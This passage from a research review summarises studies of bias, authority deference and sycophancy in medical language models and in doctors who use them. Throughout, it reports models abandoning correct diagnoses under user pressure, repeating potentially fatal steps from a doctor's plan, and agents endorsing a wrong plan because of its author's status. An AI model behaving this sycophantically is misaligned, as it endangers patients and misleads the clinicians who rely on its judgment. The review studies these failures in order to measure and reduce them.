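Agents can also work in sequence, as clinicians do when they hand over a patient. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a line of five agents to produce a treatment plan. The first added risk scores to the patient's record, and the second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan. The researchers instructed the third to play a senior clinician who favours common diagnoses and distrusts "paper data", and it proposed a wrong plan that looked safe. The fourth checked the case for allergies, dangerous treatments and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

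In ten runs, the last two agents were told nothing about the third agent's standing, and the final plan was correct every time. In ten more runs, the patient was the same and the correct plan was still in the record, but the last two agents' instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, while also warning that authorities can be wrong. Both agents endorsed the wrong plan in all ten of these runs.

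This resembles diagnostic momentum, because the auditor's endorsement made one opinion look like two. The result comes from only 20 runs of one artificial set-up. The researchers had also told the auditor to check compliance and not to add clinical reasoning, so it was a weak safeguard. They did not test a case in which the senior clinician was right and the guideline agent was wrong, where the same deference would have helped the patient.

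*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes similar failures in other medical systems. In some, the agent that made the final decision accepted a conclusion because it came from an agent labeled "Radiologist", without checking it against the case. In others, agents with the right answer gave it up under pressure from a wrong majority.

### No direct comparison with clinicians

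No published study appears to have given clinicians and models the same medical task with the same peer opinions. The nearest comparison is *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), in which groups of people and groups of models discussed a puzzle about which cards to select. When revising their choices, models followed their peers more closely than people did, although both also gave some weight to their own first answers. The puzzle was not medical, so the result may not apply to diagnosis.

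Rates from separate experiments are hard to compare because the tasks and the peers differ. Researchers could instead give models the written cases and the peers' answers from Centola's networks.

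## Are the models' tendencies inherited from human writing or produced by later training?

Language models learn from human writing, and many of their diagnostic errors resemble doctors' errors, so it is natural to say they inherited human biases. That claim can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that language models share doctors' biases can mean that models err in the same direction as doctors, for example by moving towards a diagnosis that a misleading detail suggests. Several experiments have shown this by using vignettes with and without the detail. The claim can also mean that the biases have the same relative strengths in models as in doctors. To test that, researchers must measure many biases in both groups on the same tasks. Finally, it can mean that models absorbed the biases from human text in pretraining. Comparing finished models with doctors cannot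 establish this, because the two can make the same mistake for different reasons. Researchers have to compare a model before and after each stage of training, or change the training and see whether the bias changes.

### The case for inheritance

In *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, a commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) warned that models risk inheriting and even amplifying clinicians' biases. They think medical experts can pass on biases through training data, the way they check a system, and the prompts they write. But they propose a different cause for each bias, and only some of these causes are inheritance from human writing.

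Four commercial models recommended outdated formulas that adjust estimates of kidney function and lung capacity for the patient's race. This is Mahajan and colleagues' clearest example of something learned from text, and they call it availability bias because the formulas are common in the training text. The formulas certainly came from human writing, but the models' mistake may come more from old knowledge than from biased reasoning. A doctor who had read only older textbooks would recommend the same formulas, even if she weighed evidence carefully.

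Mahajan and colleagues suggest a mechanism for anchoring that has little to do with human bias. A model writes each piece of its answer based on what came before, so an early hypothesis can influence everything that follows. If this is right, a model might anchor even if perfectly rational people had written all its training text. They say models adopt a user's wrong answer because training rewards user satisfaction.

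A Polish study from August 2026, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues), compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. The models and experts read ten fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and decided whether each person needed constant or long-term care or assistance, a decision that affects disability benefits in Poland. To test for anchoring, the researchers put the person's difficulties at the start of some descriptions and spread them evenly through others. The order had no significant effect on either experts or models, though the change may have been too subtle to detect.

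The models did resemble physicians in how often they granted support and how they defined "basic life needs". Psychologists granted support in 5.35 cases on average, physicians in 3.67 and models in 3.57. Most physicians explained "basic life needs" as eating, dressing, walking and similar activities, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models' definitions were closer to the physicians'. These results show only that the models leaned in the same direction as one profession. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference between models and physicians is weak evidence that they agree.

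However, the models scored 41.4 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, while the experts scored 29.0. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that models score this high because they are trained to sound modest. They say that the narrow view of people's needs could come from either pretraining or post-training, and recommend comparing models at successive stages to find out which.

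### Does approval teach models to agree?

Post-training usually has at least two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and developers tune the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human approval encourages sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and then examined existing data on human preferences. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. On this account, a model that gives up a correct diagnosis when a doctor objects has learned that agreement earns a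 better rating. The bias would still come from people, but from their judgments of answers rather than from what they wrote.

Later work has weakened this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

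In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. In one test, the models answered maths and medical questions, then faced objections that escalated from simple disagreement to claims of credibility, reasons and citations. Another measured how often a model sided with the user's opinion when given two options, so a model choosing at random would agree half the time.

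| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful revisions** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| **Agreement with the user's opinion** | | | | |
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
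| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The models made the most harmful revisions before any post-training. Agreement with opinions rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning, except in OLMo 3, where it rose most in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Across these tests and a third one on personal advice, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The figures for pretrained models are the least certain, because such models often continue a prompt by inventing new questions, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out those responses.

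*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also tested OLMo 3 7B and found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, whereas Yang and colleagues' three measures rose by only two to four points. The measured effect of preference training therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers define and test sycophancy.

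Even this rise may have little to do with human approval. Part of the preference data paired answers from two other models, called teachers, and labelled one teacher's answers as preferred and the other's as rejected. Training on that part alone made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than training on all the data did. The researchers then trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. A model became more sycophantic when the teacher that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Preference training can therefore pass sycophancy from one model to another even if nobody chose an answer because it agreed with the user.

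### Trusting a source and yielding to an objection

Some of these disagreements may arise because researchers have treated two behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five families, covering each available stage of training. Some prompts began with a claim, such as a professor's statement that the answer is B, followed by a multiple-choice question. In others, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

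When a claim names another answer, a model may keep its own because the claim had little influence or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two by measuring the model's lead, which is how far it prefers its own answer to the suggested one:

lead = log(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

The claim's push is the lead without the claim minus the lead with it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In an invented example, a pretrained model assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one, a lead of 1.1. After post-training, it assigns them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A claim with a push of 2 would change the pretrained model's answer but not the post-trained model's, even though it moved both equally. Someone who only counted changed answers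 would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the model less responsive to the claim.

By this measure, every pretrained model already gave a specialist professor more weight than an unreliable source, and the post-trained versions ranked sources in the same order. The tendency to yield to a bare objection came from later training. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version gave them up more often than its pretrained counterpart. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This is hard to defend under Bayes' rule, because the same objection should overturn a firm belief less often.

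The high rate of harmful revisions in Yang and colleagues' pretrained models need not contradict this. The objections given to the models could include an alternative answer and arguments for it, and a model that has only learned to continue text may simply repeat text from the prompt.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that suggested answers began to influence OLMo 2 after only a few billion tokens of training. An effect that appears so early may reflect a general tendency to repeat earlier words more than anything the model has learned about people. The model's ranking of sources, such as giving a professor more weight than an unreliable source, is more likely to have been learned from human writing. But this ranking is sensible, so a tendency learned from human text isn't necessarily a bias.

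### Swapping the tuning data

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) examined a wider range of biases by comparing pretrained models with versions that had learned to follow instructions. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), GPT-3's score for accepting invalid but believable arguments was 0.04 after pretraining, 0.55 in a version tuned on instructions, and 0.65 in one also trained on human feedback.

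The absence of a bias in a pretrained model doesn't rule out pretraining as the source, because a model that cannot do a task may show no bias on it. In a test of product choices, the pretrained GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. The study did not establish whether tuning created the biases or made the model capable enough to show tendencies it already had.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to decide between these explanations. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers tuned each model on each set separately to see the set's effect in both models. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, because chance can also change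 a model's biases.

They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what share of equipment to allocate to a project, and the biased version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. The table shows the average of the three runs for three of the biases.

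| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting valid arguments more when believable | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Following the majority | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On the belief test, OLMo scored below zero and T5 above zero, whichever data they were tuned on. To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and measured the distances between points. Models that shared pretraining were about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared tuning data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had tuned, and concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's biases.

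The evidence is weaker for the tendencies most relevant to this report. T5's average anchoring scores were higher than OLMo's with both sets of tuning data, which fits the conclusion, but individual runs varied widely. Average scores for following the majority depended more on the tuning data than on the pretrained model. This may be chance, since three runs of OLMo on the same Tulu-2 data scored 0.02, 0.27 and −0.02. Deference to authority was not among the 32 biases.

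The method may also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which might leave more of its earlier tendencies intact. They also trained only on example answers, so their main experiment does not test whether training on approval causes sycophancy.

Even if pretraining fixes the pattern, human bias in the text may not be the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate these influences. The belief test results are also hard to explain by simple inheritance, because both models were trained on human writing but only one leaned in the same direction as people, while the other leaned the opposite way.

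### Two kinds of bias inside a model?

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They compared prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with similar prompts that warned against it. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Subtracting a steering vector built from these prompts, much as Mammen and colleagues did with writing styles, reduced biased responses by 26% to 32%.

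Biases in judgment, including anchoring, responded only to strong changes in early layers. Biases such as stereotyping or preferring the first option on a list responded to gentler changes, mostly in middle layers. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a difference between deep reasoning shortcuts and shallower habits that post-training has shaped. That would be consistent with anchoring coming from pretraining and agreeableness from later training.

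The experiment does not establish whether the models' tendencies came from human writing or later training, because it included no pretrained-only versions of the models. Its test of post-training habits also measured whether models favoured the first option in opinion questions, which is different from agreeing with a user. One prompt praised the shortcut and the other warned against it, so the classifier may have recognised that advice.

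The biases may not have distinct locations in the model. Changes in random directions reduced bias almost as much as changes in the directions the researchers had extracted, and a direction taken from one family of biases worked almost as well on another. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. In Qwen, the changes that reduced judgment biases also lowered average performance on other tasks by 19 points.

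### Models do not share doctors' profile

GPT-4 largely avoided two errors that doctors make. One is neglecting base rates when interpreting a screening test, which Wang and Redelmeier tested with vignettes. The other is being misled by an earlier patient whose case looked similar, which Schmidt and colleagues tested in experiments. These results are strong evidence that the model and doctors don't share exactly the same set of biases, though each comes from few cases and an old model.

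The screening-test and look-alike results are much weaker evidence against human text as the cause. Interpreting a screening test is a standard exercise in statistics and medical courses, and a model that has read many worked solutions could learn from them how to avoid the error. The look-alike effect may depend on human memory, since a recent patient comes easily to a doctor's mind. Reading accounts of that experience need not give a model the same kind of memory.

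Bias profiles also differ greatly between models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight biases in 45 models and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Microsoft's Phi-4 and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini both resisted confirmation bias about 99% of the time, but Phi-4 resisted the influence of wording 82% of the time and Phi-3.5-mini only 26%, so no single human profile could match both. Models generally did poorly on representativeness, the tendency to judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Psychologists have often used this tendency to explain why people neglect base rates, so GPT-4's success with screening tests may not extend to less familiar problems.

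A comparison of two related models suggests that later training can change how often a model is misled by early findings. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 emergency cases from a Chinese hospital, 24 of which began with misleading findings. On those 24, DeepSeek R1 failed in 6.9% of responses and DeepSeek V3.1 in 22.2%. The two share a base-model lineage, but R1 is a variant built for reasoning. However, V3.1 scored worse than R1 overall, and the study did not test the cases without the misleading findings, so V3.1's failures may not all be due to anchoring.

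### Silence without a career

Some trainees stay silent because they fear for their careers. A model has no career and cannot share that fear, but it could still imitate the deference that results. A resident who doubts a consultant's diagnosis but enters that diagnosis in the notes leaves a record of agreement. A model trained on many such records, or on stories in which juniors defer to seniors, might learn that the senior's view usually prevails. Post-training could produce similar behaviour by rewarding agreement with users, so a deferential answer alone would not show which source it came from.

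No published study appears to have traced deference to medical authority to a particular stage of training. Yao and colleagues compared stages, but the authorities in their study were professors, and they note that earlier experiments comparing medical students with physicians included no pretrained-only models. Yang and colleagues used medical questions and objections that claimed credibility, but their overall score combines these with maths questions and other kinds of objection. Mammen and colleagues changed how models responded to a physician's endorsement by altering their activations, which shows something about how a finished model processes rank but not when it learned to do so.

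Researchers could repeat Zhu and colleagues' comparison of students and specialists using versions of open models from every stage of training. If the pretrained version already followed specialists most, later training could not have created that ranking. To test whether human writing created it, researchers would also need to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, for example with and without records in which a senior doctor's opinion settles the diagnosis.

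## What happens when a doctor and a model reason about the same patient?

A doctor who describes a patient to a language model often mentions what she suspects, and the model's reply may change her mind or make her more certain. Either can lead the other into error. Geduk and colleagues warn of a loop in which a doctor's wrong assumption shapes the model's answer, and the model's confidence then seems to confirm the assumption. Researchers have mostly measured the doctor's influence on the model and the model's influence on the doctor separately.

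### What a model does with a doctor's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the doctor's influence on the model in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes difficult real cases with expert discussion. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The models received either the vignette alone or the vignette with a doctor's differential diagnosis and recommended next steps. They were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

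One version of the doctor's list came from the published discussion and included the right diagnosis. The other represented a doctor who had not thought of that diagnosis. To create it, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis without replacing it and changed the next steps to ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly recommend. They call this version adversarial, although it represents an honest mistake.

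A model and an expert will often list some of the same diagnoses independently. To isolate the expert's influence, Lopez and colleagues first measured how much of the expert's list each model produced from the vignette alone, then subtracted that from the overlap after the model had seen the list. They ran every case 20 times in each condition because a model's answers vary. Working alone, models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs, and this rose to 93.5% once they had seen the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

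The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 points for a version of Qwen3 that does not reason before answering. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better reasoning, because a model that copied the whole list would also have included the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate copying from better reasoning. Researchers could estimate how much models copy by adding an equally plausible wrong diagnosis to the expert's list and counting how often models include it too.

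Seeing a doctor's list without the right diagnosis made the models less likely to include that diagnosis in their own lists, by 5.4 points on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without reasoning first and by 1.7 to 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings, but more reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models could list at most seven diagnoses, so the doctor's suggestions may have crowded out the right one.

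A small drop would be reasonable, since a diagnosis is somewhat less likely if a competent doctor has left it out. But that doesn't easily justify a drop of 30 points, because leaving a disease off a short list doesn't rule it out. Some of the models may have seen these published cases in pretraining, which would have helped them keep the right diagnosis, so the true effect could be larger. Lopez and colleagues checked for this and found that models had no consistent advantage on cases published before their training data ended.

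The expert lists were tidier than most doctors' notes, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only GPT-4o, using lists that 28 doctors had written for six other cases. The model shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor in 8.3% of runs when it worked alone and in 79.4% after it had seen the doctor's list. A list therefore does not have to be polished to influence GPT-4o, which is unusually easy to sway.

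### Repeating a dangerous recommendation

Clinicians rated 246 of the inexperienced doctor's next steps as potentially harmful, and 27 of those as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1% of them.

These percentages overstate what a doctor would see in a single answer. Only 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of GPT-4o's runs. The percentages also include steps that a model would have recommended anyway. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but seeing the doctor's plan raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by only about half a percentage point, so it would probably have suggested most of them without the plan. GPT-4o's average overlap rose by 34.2 points, which shows that it was clearly following the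 doctor.

In 14 of the 21 configurations, models repeated a smaller share of the steps as the potential harm increased. GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful steps and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. Models therefore seem to screen a doctor's plan to some extent, but a quarter is still a large share when the steps could kill a patient. Lopez and colleagues found that changing the prompt and discarding steps that appeared in only a minority of runs each reduced the repetition.

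### Resisting bad arguments and good ones

Doctors also argue with a model after it has answered. To study this, Lopez and colleagues took conversations in which the model's list included the right diagnosis and asked the model to choose the most likely one. If it chose wrongly, the doctor argued for the right diagnosis; otherwise, the doctor argued for a wrong diagnosis that was hard to dismiss, according to the published discussion.

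This design measures how often wrong answers are corrected and how often right answers are changed to wrong ones. Lopez and colleagues call these rates "corrigibility" and "susceptibility". Many studies, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, measure only susceptibility. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 1.2 million trials, did the same in its multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Helpful revision | Harmful revision | Difference, in points |
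|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% | about 20 |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every argument, so its agreement was almost no indication of whether the doctor was right. GPT-5 with reasoning rejected about 94% of the bad arguments but also about 73% of the good ones. Lopez and colleagues found that, across much of their sample, models that were hard to mislead were often also hard to correct.

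A test that counted only harmful revisions would rank GPT-5 with reasoning far above GPT-5 without it. Which version is more useful depends on how often the doctor is right when the doctor and the model disagree. If each were right in half of the disagreements, GPT-5 without reasoning would end up with the right diagnosis 70% of the time after the argument, GPT-5 with reasoning about 60%, and GPT-4o about 52%. At these rates, the reasoning version would do better only if the doctor were right in fewer than about 40% of disagreements.

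The comparison is not entirely fair to the reasoning models, because the two rates come from different sets of cases, each made up of those the model got wrong. If reasoning had already eliminated a model's easier mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to correct, and the model would seem more resistant to correction than it is.

Most models responded to the quality of the argument. In 20 of the 21 configurations, they followed a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the findings contradicted or that only an inexperienced doctor would consider. GPT-4o showed the same pattern but still abandoned 78.5% of its right answers for a diagnosis that only an inexperienced doctor would consider.

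GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 45.7% of its right answers when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis and 16.5% when the doctor merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude examines an explicit argument critically but treats a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though they did not test this.

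### A remark before or after the answer

A misleading remark can have a much larger effect after a model has answered. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the 1,273 US licensing exam questions used in BiasMedQA. Some misleading remarks were in the original question, and others came in a second message after the model's first answer. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models, including MedGemma, which Google built for medical use.

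| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Remark about a similar recent case, in the question | 88.3% | 92.2% | 76.8% |
| Remark about a similar recent case, after the answer | 34.0% | 87.2% | 77.5% |
| Senior clinician's wrong opinion, after the answer | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Several colleagues' wrong opinion, after the answer | 69.0% | 93.0% | 83.2% |
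| Misleading passage "found" by the user, after the answer | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Request to remove unsupported assumptions, after the answer | 69.6% | 91.8% | 84.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost three points when the question mentioned a similar recent case, but 57 when the mention came after its answer. The two remarks were worded differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap. The other two models in the table showed much smaller differences or none.

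The last row shows that Claude's accuracy fell even when the prompt hinted at no other answer. A request to remove unsupported assumptions lowered it to 69.6%, almost exactly as much as telling Claude that several colleagues disagreed. The apparent effect of social proof on Claude may therefore be an effect of asking it to reconsider. The senior clinician's opinion and the remark about a recent case each lowered its accuracy more.

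Misleading passages reduced every model's accuracy far more than a senior clinician's opinion did, except for the smallest model, MedGemma 4B, where the gap was narrower. GPT-4.1 had written the passages in advance, and they were meant to be medically accurate and to support the second most likely option without contradicting the right answer. GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to the senior clinician's opinion but lost nearly half of its accuracy when shown the passages.

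The loss of 45 points suggests that the passage influenced GPT-4.1 too much. A doctor's effort to find a passage is some evidence that it matters, but general information about a disease adds little to a case that already describes the patient in detail. Doctors may paste such text into a conversation without meaning to persuade the model, and some systems retrieve it automatically. Manczak and colleagues did not test how much accurate passages would have helped.

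In 85% of the combinations that Manczak and colleagues tried, misleading messages did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

### How doctors respond to a machine's advice

Machines can also influence people's judgment, and research on this is older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the study of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, to aviation. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that computers had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

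In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when they believe it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each physician diagnosed eight cases using written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the physicians that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

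Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a machine had produced it, but they were no less likely to follow it. In both groups of physicians, inaccurate advice substantially lowered accuracy, whatever its label. The physicians therefore had trouble rejecting wrong advice from any source, as the Dutch residents did, and showed no special trust in machines.

Individuals differed widely. Among the radiologists, 28% were right in both cases with inaccurate advice and 28% were wrong in both. Among the other physicians, 17% were right in both and 42% were wrong in both. Gaube and colleagues call those who were wrong in both "susceptible", but two cases are too few to establish a lasting trait. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some of these physicians might have made the same mistakes alone. The physicians were less confident when they were wrong, which could have prompted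 them to ask a colleague.

Experience partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

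McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports a study that compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice, which shows whether wrong advice is worse than none. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without advice and 2.9 percentage points higher when they saw predictions from a standard AI model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its predictions, the loss was 9.1 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers, led by Jabbour, concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

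### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

These older systems gave a label or a short recommendation, while a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such errors in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

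Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, and the rest could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. All could also use conventional sources. Looking at the AI's advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups looked at it.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
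|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was flawed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases where it appeared. The physicians did worse with flawed advice despite twenty hours of training. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

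The physicians' trust may have been reasonable, since GPT-4o does well on cases like these and a doctor who has learned this should give its advice considerable weight. But they also had the full case and other references, and the trial cannot show how many checked the advice and were convinced by it and how many did not check. The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the effect of the errors compared with good advice, not with no advice. A later trial tested whether warnings make doctors more discerning.

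Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a well-documented tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. It reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

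Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, observed both kinds of mistake in the same doctors. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone and metabolic cases, saw the answers of a medical model called PULSE, and could then revise their own. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned some right ones, but every specialist's accuracy improved overall. Their final diagnoses were right in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases, compared with 57.3% for PULSE, so each specialist would have scored higher by copying the model every time.

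### Who should answer first?

A doctor who sees the model's answer first may anchor on it, but if she answers first and includes her opinion in the prompt, the model may anchor on that opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

The study used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticise both. In the model-first group, 27 physicians entered the vignette and saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using conventional sources, pasted them into the system with the vignette, and then kept or revised their answers. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and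 the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional sources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the model than with conventional sources, whether the model or the doctor went first. The model-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the doctor-first group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), in a trial that Everett and colleagues had designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). In the doctor-first group, consulting the model raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

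The model alone scored higher than the doctors, so any arrangement that moved them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The advantage of putting the model first might therefore disappear, or reverse, with a model that was wrong more often. The trial used only six written cases, and the doctors did not have to gather information from a patient.

Everett and colleagues then examined whether the model had reasoned independently, using 29 cases from each group. The model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases but only 3% of the model-first cases. The researchers attribute the difference to the model anchoring on the doctor's answers, which it had seen in the doctor-first group. Lopez and colleagues later tested this more directly by giving GPT-4o the same case with and without a doctor's list, and obtained a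 similar result. The low overlap in the model-first group also suggests that those doctors did not simply copy the model's list, which they had read before writing their own diagnoses.

An earlier experiment on images shows that a doctor can both gain and lose by committing to an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own. The AI worked from the image alone, so the radiologists could not influence it.

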